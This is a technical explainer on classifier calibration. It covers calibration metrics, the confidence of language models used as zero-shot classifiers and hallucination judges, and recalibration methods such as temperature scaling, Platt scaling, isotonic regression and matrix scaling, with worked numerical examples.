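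Another repair, the debiased estimator, subtracts an estimate of the noise from each bin's squared gap. Even if the true gap in a bin is zero, the observed squared gap averages c(1 − c)/n, where c is the true share of positives and n is the number of cases. In example A, with ten people per group, this is 0.175/10 = 0.0175, more than the overconfident scores' true squared error of 0.014. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that the debiased estimator needs labelled cases in proportion to the square root of the number of bins, while the ordinary estimator needs them in proportion to the number of bins. Going from 25 bins to 100 would then require about twice as many cases instead of four times as many. The correction applies to squared gaps, though, and does not recover errors that cancel within a bin.

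Calibration error can jump when the scores barely change, even with unlimited data and no bins. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses this property in detail. If everybody in example A gets a score of 0.5, the error is zero. If groups 1 and 2 instead get 0.499 and groups 3 and 4 get 0.501, the error rises to 0.251, because 75% of the people who score 0.499 are positive, compared with 25% of those who score 0.501.

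*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) removes the jump by averaging the errors of cases with nearby scores, using a bell-shaped weight, before taking absolute values. The errors at 0.499 and 0.501 then nearly cancel, as they should if the aim is to measure how far the scores are from a calibrated set. Smoothing replaces the choice of bins with a choice of how widely to average, but their software makes that choice automatically.

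#### Fitting a rising curve

Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend drawing the reliability diagram by isotonic regression, which doesn't require choosing a number of bins and assumes only that the share of positives never falls as the score rises. The procedure starts with each case in its own bin and merges neighbouring bins whenever the share of positives drops between them. In Flach's eight forecasts, the only such drop is from the fourth (rain) to the fifth (dry). Merging them gives the curve 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.

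The same fit measures miscalibration as the improvement in the Brier score when the fitted values replace the forecasts. Here the score improves from 0.125 to 0.0625, but with only eight forecasts, most of this improvement comes from fitting noise. To show how far a curve could depart from perfect calibration by chance, Dimitriadis and colleagues add a band that covers 90% of the curves a calibrated forecaster would produce. In their solar flare data, the Korean agency's curve stays mostly inside the band, and its miscalibration is 0.007, compared with 0.034 for Trinity College Dublin. But Trinity's forecasts separated days with flares from days without them better, with a resolution of 0.052 compared with the Korean agency's 0.035.

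#### Running totals

Cumulative measures need no bins and no curve. Sort the n cases by score, and keep a running total of outcome minus score, divided by n:

C(k) = (1/n) × sum over the k lowest-scoring cases of (outcome − score)

The Kuiper measure is the highest value that C reaches minus the lowest, counting the starting value of zero. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) also defines a Kolmogorov–Smirnov version, which is the largest distance of C from zero.

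In overconfident example A, C rises from 0 to 0.035 after group 4 and 0.071 after group 3, then falls to 0.026 because the scores in groups 2 and 1 are too high. The Kuiper measure, which is the largest net error over any unbroken range of scores, is therefore 0.071. Here that range is groups 3 and 4, which contain five positives but have scores that add up to only 2.14. The shortfall of 2.86 is 7.1% of the 40 cases. Dimitriadis and colleagues admire the mathematics of such measures but find them hard to interpret, and indeed 0.071 doesn't mean that a typical score is wrong by 0.071.

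#### Testing the correction on new cases

The newest of these estimators, from *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), fits a recalibration map, a function that turns scores into better probabilities, on four-fifths of the labelled cases. It then checks the map on the remaining fifth, and rotates until every case has been held out once. To estimate the average absolute error, it uses only the direction of the map's correction. A case contributes outcome minus score if the map would raise its score, and score minus outcome if the map would lower it.

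When the map moves every score in the right direction in overconfident example A, the average is again 0.117. If it wrongly raised group 1's scores, that group would contribute −0.088 instead of 0.088, and the estimate would drop to 0.073. For a calibrated classifier, outcome minus score averages zero whichever way the map moves the scores. A bad map can therefore only lower the estimate on average, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true error, apart from sampling noise. V-ECE rounds negative totals up to zero. A variant reports overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

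Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 classifiers trained on real tabular datasets. The true calibration error of a real classifier is unknown, so they kept the scores but drew new labels from a fitted curve, which then served as the truth. Most of the estimators that were fitted and evaluated on the same cases overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of draws. The V-ECE variants overestimated it in 13% to 34% of draws and usually underestimated it. The default V-ECE recovered a median of 84% of the absolute error but only 37% of the squared error.

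The older ECE did better than its reputation suggests. With 15 equal-mass bins, it was statistically tied with the default V-ECE on the absolute error, and only a variant of V-ECE beat both. The test sets had between 915 and 10,177 cases, so the result doesn't show that ECE is reliable on a few hundred. Most of the classifiers were also well calibrated, with a median true calibration error of 0.012, and the measures might rank differently on poorly calibrated ones.

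### Why a low ECE is not enough

An uninformative classifier can have a lower calibration error than an excellent one, even when the error is estimated accurately. Flach imagines 20 positives and 10 negatives. A model that gives every case a score of 2/3 has an ECE of zero and a log loss of 0.637. A second model always gives 0.9 to the correct class, so it makes no mistakes. Its log loss is 0.105, but its ECE is 0.1.

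The same thing happens in real comparisons. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, ranked 21 models on a collection of two-class problems with tabular data. One model always predicted the class average from its training data. It had the best average rank, 3.16, on a binned calibration index (one minus each bin's gap as a fraction of the largest gap possible there, averaged over cases). TabICL, a neural network pretrained for tables, led on log loss and the Brier score, with average ranks of 2.52 and 2.99. Naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and a basic neural network tended to do worse on log loss than the constant prediction.

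Ferrer and Ramos favour proper scoring rules for comparing classifiers and object to the usual remedy of reporting accuracy or AUROC next to ECE. If one system has the lower ECE and the other makes fewer errors, the two metrics don't determine which to use, whereas a proper scoring rule gives a single answer.

They accept only one use of calibration metrics, which is deciding whether to add a recalibration step. Even for that, they prefer to measure how much recalibration would reduce a proper scoring rule's loss, which they call calibration loss. Isotonic diagrams and the squared version of V-ECE measure much the same thing.

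Their advice is persuasive for choosing a classifier to make decisions about individual cases, but it is too strong for uses that depend on the scores' numerical values. For example, one can estimate how many of the 40 people in example A are positive by adding up their scores. The overconfident scores add up to 18.9, whereas a constant score of 0.5 gives the correct count of 20, despite its worse Brier score. An expected metric is also calculated as if the scores were accurate probabilities, so anyone who relies on such a metric needs to know the calibration error itself.

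### Language models as classifiers

Many people now sort text with general-purpose language models and no task-specific training. A language model doesn't automatically come with one score per case, so the first decision is how to get one. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared several ways on eleven open-weight models and five datasets with between 3 and 151 labels. Their AUROC is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one, and their ECE is the version based on confidence in the predicted class. These are averages over nine of the models:

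| Source of the confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (treat every answer as certain) | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| Percentage stated after the answer | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Five-step verbal scale, stated after the answer | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is true | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
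| Probability of the label's text | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| The same, averaged over the points where labels diverge | 0.754 | 0.185 | 0.211 |

Accuracy was about 0.72 in every row. The first row is a useful check, because ECE equals the error rate when every answer counts as certain.

The best method depends on whether ECE or AUROC is used to compare them. The verbal scale has the lowest ECE, but it is considerably worse than the label probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, partly because it has only five steps, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". Cook and Song chose to treat these steps as 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Different percentages in the same order would change the ECE but not the AUROC.

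The verbal scale does better on both the Brier score and ECE, so it is the better choice for someone who has to use the raw numbers. With some labelled data, the choice may well be different, because recalibration can correct the values of the label probabilities but can't separate two answers that share a step on the verbal scale. Cook and Song expect recalibration to help the label probabilities, but they didn't test it.

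The averages also hide large differences between models. Qwen 3.5 9B, with the method in the last row, had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.793. The much larger Gemma 4 31B was more accurate (0.80 against 0.75), but its ECE was 0.107 with the verbal scale and 0.190 with one of the label-probability methods. Jev 1.13.0, a commercial classifier trained to give calibrated decisions, had an ECE of 0.086 and an AUROC of 0.801. The Qwen result is the best of many combinations on the same five datasets, so some of its advantage is probably luck.

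Some of this miscalibration may come from post-training, the stage that teaches a model that only continues text to follow instructions. Cook and Song cite a 2022 report by Kadavath and colleagues that instruction tuning made token probabilities less well calibrated. But neither Cook and Song nor Liu and colleagues compared models before and after post-training in their own experiments, so the two studies don't show whether this is still true of 2026 models or how much of the miscalibration it explains.

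### Judges of hallucination

Liu and colleagues tested five "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text, and one text-generating model, gpt-6-sol. The task was to spot five types of hallucination in 9,852 items from six datasets. All six judges were overconfident on average. For four of the decision models, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.04 to 0.12, and ECE was between 0.083 and 0.136. The fifth, gpt-6-luna, had an ECE of 0.187, and gpt-6-sol 0.157. (The comparison with gpt-6-sol is a little uneven, because it had to state its own probabilities.)

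An average gap of 0.16 does not show how many errors were made with high confidence. gpt-6-sol gave at least 0.9 confidence to 88% of its decisions, and these contained 69% of its errors. A reviewer who checked only the decisions below 0.9 would miss most of the errors. The decision model clef gave at least 0.9 confidence to only 25% of its decisions, and these contained 10% of its errors.

Confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.73 for the decision models. A lower ECE again didn't guarantee better ranking. Averaged over those models, ECE was lower for contradicted facts than for fabricated ones (0.103 against 0.134), but so was AUROC (0.70 against 0.75).

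A decision model's overconfidence depended more on the dataset than on the model. Differences between datasets accounted for 58% of the variation in the gap between confidence and accuracy, and differences between models for 15%. A calibration figure from one dataset is therefore weak evidence about calibration on another. The average gap for gpt-6-luna was 0.18, but it was 0.31 on answers that conflicted with their source material or lacked support in it. Its verdicts on these answers were right less than half the time at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95.

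## How do the recalibration methods work?

A recalibration map changes a trained classifier's scores but not the classifier itself, so the same methods work for a decision tree, a neural network or a commercial model available only through its scores. Fitting a map means choosing a family of functions and finding the member with the lowest loss on labelled cases. The families differ partly because their inventors designed them to correct different distortions.

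### Where the distortions come from

A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side. Its output is a signed distance from the boundary, which can be any number. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) rescaled these distances to run from 0 to 1, and most fell in the middle of the range. The rescaled scores were less extreme than the observed frequencies of the positive class, which gives the reliability diagram an S shape. Boosted trees, in which each new tree concentrates on the cases that earlier trees got wrong, produced the same shape on seven of eight datasets. scikit-learn's manual attributes the shape to both methods' focus on difficult cases near the boundary.

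For AdaBoost, the classic boosting algorithm, we can work out the distortion exactly. AdaBoost adds up the weighted votes of its trees into a total F and tries to minimise the average of exp(−yF), where y is 1 for positives and −1 for negatives. If a case has a chance p of being positive, its expected loss is

p·exp(−F) + (1 − p)·exp(F)

which is lowest when F is half the logit of p. Doubling F and converting it to a probability should therefore recover p. Anyone who skips the doubling gets the underconfident scores of example A. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) reports that this correction works well for trees with a single split. With trees powerful enough to separate the training data completely, however, the corrected values all go to 0 or 1.

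Random forests can be underconfident for a different reason, which Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also explain. A forest averages the predictions of many trees. If a case's true probability is 0, the forest outputs 0 only if every tree does, and any error raises the average. Errors can likewise only lower the average when the true probability is 1, so forests rarely predict values close to 0 or 1.

Naive Bayes errs in the opposite direction. It multiplies the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent within each class, so if two features record the same measurement, it counts that measurement twice. When the classes are equally common and all the evidence appears twice, this squares the odds, so a case with true odds of 9 gets odds of 81, as in the overconfident version of example A.

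The small neural networks that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested in 2005 were well calibrated without recalibration, but by 2017 researchers were finding that deep networks were badly overconfident. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues describe a typical cause in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025). Once a network separates its training cases well, it can keep lowering its training loss by moving its probabilities closer to 0 and 1. That confidence is unjustified on new cases, where the network makes more mistakes. Models that see each training example only once are less prone to this and are often well calibrated, but fine-tuning them with repeated passes over a small dataset can make them overconfident.

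The last common distortion comes from deliberately "balancing" the training data. When positives are rare, people often duplicate them, discard negatives or give positives extra weight. Suppose we train a classifier on example A with three copies of every positive. Group 1 then has 27 positives and 1 negative, so a classifier that learns these proportions gives it a score of 27/28 = 0.964. The odds triple in every group, which produces the upward-shifted scores.

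In *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) tested several ways of balancing the classes with seven classifiers on 73 datasets. Balancing improved log loss on the rarer class but worsened it on the more common class and overall.

### When only the base rate is wrong

This distortion has an exact remedy that requires no fitting. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive are the odds of the base rate multiplied by a factor that depends only on how typical the case is of each class. If the classes themselves look the same as before, changing the base rate from π to π′ affects only the first part, so

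new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

In the tripled data, 60 of the 80 training cases are positive, so the base-rate odds are 3, compared with 1 in the real population. Dividing every score's odds by 3 turns group 1's odds of 27 back into 9 and restores the original scores in all four groups. On the logit scale, this subtracts log 3 from every score, so the order of cases doesn't change.

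One can instead keep the scores and move the threshold. If the ratio of positives to negatives was r in training and is r′ in use, a threshold of r/(r + r′) gives the same decisions as correcting the scores and using a threshold of 0.5. Silva Filho and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on balanced classes and used where positives are four times as common as negatives. Its threshold should fall to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

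The formula needs both base rates, and it assumes that the scores were calibrated for the training mix. It is only approximate after SMOTE, a popular balancing method that invents positives by interpolating between pairs of real ones, because the invented cases change what a typical positive looks like. If the link between features and labels has changed as well, the correction can be badly wrong. (Estimating a new base rate without labels is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

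### Why the map needs its own data

Correcting other distortions requires labelled cases, which shouldn't be the ones used to train the classifier. A classifier usually does better on its training data than on new data. In the extreme case, it gives every training positive a higher score than every training negative. The best-fitting map is then a step from 0 to 1, which would make the scores of new cases far too extreme. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana therefore trained each model on 4,000 cases and fitted the maps on 1,000 others. They note that these separate cases can also be used to choose between models and settings.

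When labels are scarce, cross-validation avoids setting a fixed portion aside. One splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a classifier on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until every part has been scored. By default, scikit-learn then fits a separate map for each of the five classifiers and averages the five calibrated probabilities. It can instead pool all the held-out scores, fit one map on them, and apply it to a classifier trained on all the data. This makes predictions faster, but the map is fitted on scores from classifiers other than the final one.

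Holding out data leaves fewer cases for training the classifier. Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that this makes before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret, since the smaller training set and the recalibration map both affect the result.

### Maps for two classes

In the table below, s is the original score, z is its logit, and σ is the function that turns a logit back into a probability, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

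| Method | New probability | Fitted numbers | Order of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/T) | 1 | Kept |
| Platt scaling on logits | σ(az + b) | 2 | Kept if a > 0 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | σ(as + b) | 2 | Kept if a > 0 |
| Beta calibration | σ(a log s − b log(1 − s) + c) | 3 | Kept if a and b are positive |
| Quadratic scaling | σ(az² + bz + c) | 3 | Can reverse |
| Spline calibration | A smooth curve S(s) | Depends on the smoothing | Can reverse |
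| Histogram binning | Share of positives in the bin | One per bin | Can reverse; creates ties |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step function | One per step | Never reverses; creates ties |
| Venn–Abers | Combines two isotonic fits | Depends on the data | Never reverses; can create ties |

#### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T. A temperature above 1 moves the scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. With T = 2, it exactly undoes the overconfident version of example A:

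| Overconfident score | Logit | Logit ÷ 2 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.988 | 4.394 | 2.197 | 0.9 |
| 0.692 | 0.811 | 0.405 | 0.6 |
| 0.155 | −1.695 | −0.847 | 0.3 |
| 0.059 | −2.773 | −1.386 | 0.2 |

The log loss falls from 0.609 to 0.527, so the whole calibration error of 0.082 disappears and only the refinement error is left.

Fitting T means minimising log loss on the labelled cases. *Rethinking Early Stopping* recommends searching for α = 1/T instead, because the loss is convex in α, so its slope never decreases as α grows. The best α is where the slope is zero. Bisection finds it by checking the sign of the slope at the midpoint of an interval, keeping the half that contains the zero, and repeating. In this example, the slope is positive at α = 1 and zero at α = 0.5.

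Temperature scaling can't move a score of 0.5, so it can't correct some of the error in the upward-shifted scores. Group 3, for example, has a score of 0.5625 but a true chance of 0.3. The best temperature for the upward-shifted scores, about 1.8, lowers group 3's score only to 0.53.

#### Platt scaling

Platt scaling multiplies the classifier's logit by a slope a and adds an intercept b. The intercept corrects a constant shift, so if every logit is 1.10 too high, a = 1 and b = −1.10 restore the original scores exactly. John Platt introduced the method in 1999 to turn the distances from support vector machines into probabilities. It is fitted by logistic regression with the classifier's output as the only input.

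Platt added one precaution. If the labelled cases happen to be perfectly separated, the best slope is infinite. He therefore replaced the labels 1 and 0 with

(N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for positives and 1/(N₋ + 2) for negatives

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of each. With 20 positives and 20 negatives, the targets are 0.955 and 0.045, so the slope stays finite. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) explains that these values follow from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels. Lin and colleagues (2007), in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, later published an improved fitting algorithm that provably converges and avoids numerical difficulties.

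The name "Platt scaling" now refers to two different maps, because many people apply the method to scores that are already probabilities. Some software first converts these to logits, but scikit-learn can use the probabilities directly. For the overconfident scores of example A, Platt scaling fitted to the logits recovers the true chances exactly (ignoring Platt's adjusted labels). When it is fitted to the probabilities instead, the best fit is 0.85, 0.68, 0.26 and 0.21, compared with true chances of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2.

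Platt scaling on probabilities can damage scores that were already calibrated. In example A, it changes the original scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.88 and 0.63. Silva Filho and colleagues describe this effect when they warn that logistic calibration will "decalibrate" a calibrated classifier. The warning doesn't apply to Platt scaling on logits, which leaves the scores unchanged when a = 1 and b = 0.

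#### Why a straight line, and when it should bend

There is a theoretical reason to expect a straight line on the logit scale. Suppose the classifier's logits follow a bell curve in each class, with mean m₁ for positives and m₀ for negatives, and the same variance v. The logarithm of the ratio between the two curves at z is

(m₁ − m₀)z/v − (m₁² − m₀²)/(2v)

Adding the logit of the base rate to the log-likelihood ratio gives the true logit, which therefore has the form az + b. Temperature scaling also requires b = 0, which holds when the classes are equally common and m₀ = −m₁.

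If the variances differ, the z² terms no longer cancel and the correct map is a parabola in the logit. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) derives this and proposes quadratic scaling, which adds a z² term to the logistic regression. Because a parabola changes direction, the calibrated probability can't rise with the logit everywhere. Suppose the classes are equally common, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 for positives, and a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1 for negatives. As the logit decreases, the probability falls until about −1.67 and then rises. A logit of −4, which looks like a very confident negative, has a 66% chance of being positive because the positives are so much more spread out. This reversal is correct if the logits still follow the bell curves that far out, but there are usually few labelled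 cases there to check.

#### Beta calibration

Beta calibration assumes that the scores in each class follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The logarithm of the ratio of two beta densities is a weighted sum of log s and log(1 − s) plus a constant, where s is the score, and this gives the formula in the table. The method is fitted by logistic regression on those two logarithms, with the constraint that neither weight can make the map fall as the score rises.

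Setting a = b gives Platt scaling on logits. Using different values for a and b allows different corrections near 0 and near 1. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a score of 0.01 stays at 0.01, 0.5 drops to 0.41, and 0.99 drops to 0.91. No straight line on the logit scale can produce all three results.

#### Splines

A cubic spline is a chain of cubic curves that join smoothly. Spline calibration fits one to the labelled cases by minimising the loss plus a penalty on curvature:

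loss + λ ∫ S″(s)² ds

A small λ lets the curve follow every fluctuation in the labels, and a very large λ keeps it nearly straight. This makes spline calibration more flexible than beta calibration, but its basic formula allows the curve to fall, so it can reverse the order of cases.

A variant fits the spline to a running total instead. It sorts the cases by score and, at each point, calculates the share of all cases that are positive and have scores up to that point. This total is much smoother than the labels, and its slope at any point is the calibrated probability there.

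### Counting instead of fitting a formula

The remaining methods for two classes estimate probabilities by counting positives among neighbouring cases. Take eight labelled cases, sorted by score:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with its bin's share of positives. In *CalArena*, a large benchmark of recalibration methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) credit the method to Zadrozny and Elkan's *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*. With two bins divided at 0.5, the four lower cases get 2/4 = 0.5 and the four upper ones get 3/4 = 0.75. With five equal-width bins, the new probabilities are 1, 0, 1, 0 and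 1, which is absurd because a score of 0.10 now means certainly positive and one of 0.70 certainly negative. Bins with equal numbers of cases avoid very small counts, but a higher bin can still have a lower share of positives.

#### Pooling by hand

Isotonic regression, which came up earlier as a way to draw reliability diagrams, removes such reversals by merging neighbouring bins. The result is the non-decreasing function with the lowest squared error on the labelled cases. On the eight cases above, the merging algorithm, known as pool adjacent violators, compares shares of positives as follows:

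1. Case 1 has a share of 1 and case 2 has 0. The share falls, so merge them. Their combined share is 1/2.
2. Case 3 has 0, which is lower than 1/2. Merging it gives a block of three cases with a share of 1/3.
3. Cases 4 and 5 both have 1, so they can stay as they are for now.
4. Case 6 has 0. Merging it with case 5 gives 1/2, but this is lower than case 4's share of 1, so case 4 has to join them. The block of three has a share of 2/3.
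5. Cases 7 and 8 both have 1, so there is nothing more to merge.

The result is 1/3 for cases 1 to 3, 2/3 for cases 4 to 6, and 1 for cases 7 and 8. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps the order of cases, whether or not the distortion follows a simple formula.

This flexibility has two drawbacks. Cases 4, 5 and 6 had different scores and now tie, so their order is lost, which can change the AUROC. The top block also has a probability of exactly 1, based on just two cases. If a future case with a score of 0.95 is negative, its log loss is infinite.

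Centred isotonic regression addresses the ties by assigning each block's share to the block's mean score and drawing straight lines between these points. The first three blocks have mean scores of 0.20, 0.567 and 0.90. Case 4 then gets 0.56 and case 6 gets 0.80, so they no longer tie.

#### Venn–Abers predictors

Venn–Abers predictors address the overconfidence of small blocks by running isotonic regression twice for each new case. Suppose the new case has a score of 0.97. First we label it 0 and add it to the eight cases. It has to merge with cases 7 and 8, so the share of cases labelled 1 in its block is p₀ = 2/3. Then we label it 1 instead, which gives p₁ = 1. The resulting probability range, 0.67 to 1, is wide because there are so few cases. With thousands of labelled cases, the range is usually narrow because one extra label makes little difference.

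A user who needs a single number can combine them as

p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁)

which is 1/(1/3 + 1) = 0.75 here, instead of the 1 that isotonic regression gave. The formula is a compromise between the two fits. If the case is positive, p has a higher log loss than p₁ would have had, and if it is negative, p has a higher log loss than p₀. The formula makes these two increases equal. The theoretical guarantees of Venn–Abers predictors concern the pair of probabilities, however, and they don't automatically carry over to the combined number.

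### More than two classes

With k classes, a classifier usually turns a list of k logits into probabilities using the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides by their sum. Several methods adjust the logits before this step. (If only the probabilities are available, their logarithms serve as logits.)

| Method | New logits | Fitted numbers | With 10 classes | With 100 classes |
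|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z/T | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | aᵢzᵢ + bᵢ for each class i | 2k | 20 | 200 |
| Matrix scaling | Wz + b | k(k + 1) | 110 | 10,100 |

Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. But with more than two classes, unlike with two, it can change how cases rank by their probability for a given class. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24 for classes 1, 2 and 3, and another has 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. A temperature of 2 changes their class 1 probabilities to 0.42 and 0.47, so the second case now ranks higher. Flattening the probabilities lowers the first case's class 1 probability more because its other two classes are both moderately likely.

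Vector scaling gives each class its own slope and intercept. Matrix scaling also lets every class's logit affect every other class's probability, which helps if a classifier confuses cats with dogs much more often than with lorries. Both methods can change the predicted class. The argument from bell curves extends to these methods. If the logits in each class follow a many-dimensional bell curve of the same shape, matrix scaling is the correct map. If the shapes differ, the correct map is quadratic and has k³ + k² + k parameters for k classes, or 1,110 for ten classes. *Structured Matrix Scaling* does not fit the quadratic map.

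Matrix scaling can overfit badly when there are few labelled cases per fitted parameter. Dirichlet calibration applies the same formula to log-probabilities, and derives that formula from the Dirichlet distribution, the many-class version of the beta distribution. It limits overfitting by penalising large intercepts and large off-diagonal entries of the matrix W, which link different classes.

Structured matrix scaling makes the penalties depend on the amount of data. It applies temperature scaling first, so that the logits of confident and cautious classifiers have a similar size. It then writes W as the identity matrix plus a diagonal correction v and an off-diagonal correction M. With all the tuning constants set to 1 and squared penalties, it minimises

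average log loss + (k/n)‖b‖² + (k/n)‖v‖² + (k(k − 1)/n)‖M‖²

where n is the number of labelled cases and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of the entries. With 10 classes and 1,000 cases, the penalty weight is 0.01 for the diagonal corrections and 0.09 for the off-diagonal ones. With 10,000 cases, both are ten times smaller. When data are scarce, the penalties hold all the corrections near zero and the result is close to plain temperature scaling. More data allow it to behave first like vector scaling and then like matrix scaling.

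#### One class against the rest

Any two-class method can also handle k classes. For each class, one fits a separate map that predicts whether a case belongs to that class or to any of the others. The k new probabilities rarely add up to 1, so one divides them by their sum. That last step can undo the calibration that the maps achieved. Here is an example with three classes and ten cases of each of two kinds:

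| Kind | Predicted | Actual shares | After the three maps | After dividing by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 |
| Q | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.0 |

The score for class 1 is 0.6 in all twenty cases, and 8 + 4 = 12 of them belong to the class, so its map leaves the score at 0.6. The other two maps correct their scores to the actual shares. Each class is now calibrated on its own, but the probabilities add up to 0.8 for kind P and 1.2 for kind Q. Dividing by these sums makes the probability of class 2 too high for P and too low for Q, but it brings the probabilities of class 1 closer to the actual shares.

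More fundamentally, each map receives only one number from the list, so the map for class 1 can't treat P and Q differently even though their full lists differ. In the 40-case example from the section on definitions, every class was already calibrated on its own, so ideal one-against-the-rest maps would change nothing and the errors in the full lists would remain. Methods such as matrix scaling take the whole list as input, so they can represent such differences, although their formulas may not fit them exactly.

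### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

All these methods run after training. *Rethinking Early Stopping* argues that, because recalibration is available, training should end at a different point.

Training a neural network usually takes many passes over the training data, called epochs. The standard procedure measures the loss on separate validation data after each epoch and keeps the version of the network with the lowest loss. That loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, which may reach their minimums at different times. For example, the network can become more overconfident while it is still getting better at separating the classes.

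Suppose the errors at two epochs are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Calibration error | Refinement error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 20 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Epoch 40 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The standard rule selects epoch 20, whose loss would fall to 0.30 after perfect recalibration. Epoch 40 has a larger calibration error, but recalibration would remove that too, leaving a loss of 0.27. Ignoring calibration error during training and choosing the epoch with the lowest refinement error would therefore have given a lower final loss.

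Choosing the epoch with the lowest refinement error requires measuring that error after every epoch. Berta and colleagues prove that, for any proper scoring rule, refinement error equals the lowest loss achievable by applying any function to the scores. Searching over all functions would overfit the validation data, so they approximate the search with temperature scaling. After each epoch, they fit a temperature and record the remaining validation loss. They keep the network from the epoch where this loss is lowest, then fit its final temperature as usual. The method adds only one quick temperature fit per epoch to ordinary training, so a fast bisection search is useful.

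They also show why the two errors can reach their minimums at different times during training, even in a very simple model. The model has two equally common classes that follow bell curves of the same shape, centred on opposite points, and a linear classifier. The direction of the classifier's weights determines how well it separates the classes, while their overall size determines how extreme its probabilities are. For each direction that does better than chance, exactly one size makes the classifier calibrated, and temperature scaling can find that size after training without changing the direction. Training may not reach the best direction and the right size at the same time.

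In experiments with two image-recognition networks, each trained ten times on each of three datasets, the new rule generally gave a lower test log loss than standard stopping followed by temperature scaling. Its gains were also more consistent than those from stopping at the highest validation accuracy. On tabular data with at least 10,000 cases, the rule helped on most datasets, both for neural networks and for boosted trees, where it can be used to choose the number of trees. The results were noisier on small or easy datasets.

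The rule depends on how well temperature scaling removes the calibration error. If temperature scaling can't fully correct a network's miscalibration, some calibration error stays in the estimate and can still influence the choice of epoch. A more flexible map, such as isotonic regression, would remove more of this error but also fit more noise in the validation data.

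## Which recalibration methods work best, and where do they fail?

Each map in the last section suits a particular kind of distortion, but nobody knows in advance which kind a real classifier has, so the choice of map is partly empirical. In *CalArena*, the largest comparison so far, Berta and colleagues tested 19 methods for two classes and 19 for more than two. They ran nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a trained classifier with a dataset. They fitted the maps on the classifier's validation predictions and judged them on its test predictions.

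### How to score a map

Comparing recalibration maps doesn't require estimating calibration error, which is difficult. Berta and colleagues use a proper scoring rule to measure post-hoc improvement, the loss before recalibration minus the loss after it. A map can't lower refinement error, so any improvement must come from lower calibration error. Any information the map loses by merging scores reduces the measured improvement.

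The overconfident scores in example A have a Brier score of 0.189. Halving their logits lowers it to 0.175, while giving everyone a score of 0.5 raises it to 0.25. ECE would rate the two maps as equally good because both remove the calibration error completely.

Berta and colleagues use the Brier score as their main loss because log loss can be infinite. They rank the methods by win rate, the share of competitors that a method beats in an average experiment. The competitors include leaving the scores unchanged.

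### Two classes

Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on logits and beta calibration have the best average win rates for two classes, followed by spline calibration. The top three are all forms of logistic regression.

How much recalibration methods help depends on the classifier. The table gives average improvements for some of the methods on classical tabular models (832 experiments), newer tabular models (314) and image classifiers (13). The last column gives the improvement in ECE on the classical models.

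| Method | Brier, classical tabular | Brier, newer tabular | Brier, images | ECE, classical tabular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 | 0.0025 | 0.032 | 0.009 |
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 | 0.0025 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| Spline calibration | 0.0035 | 0.0022 | 0.029 | 0.010 |
| Venn–Abers | 0.0028 | 0.0016 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
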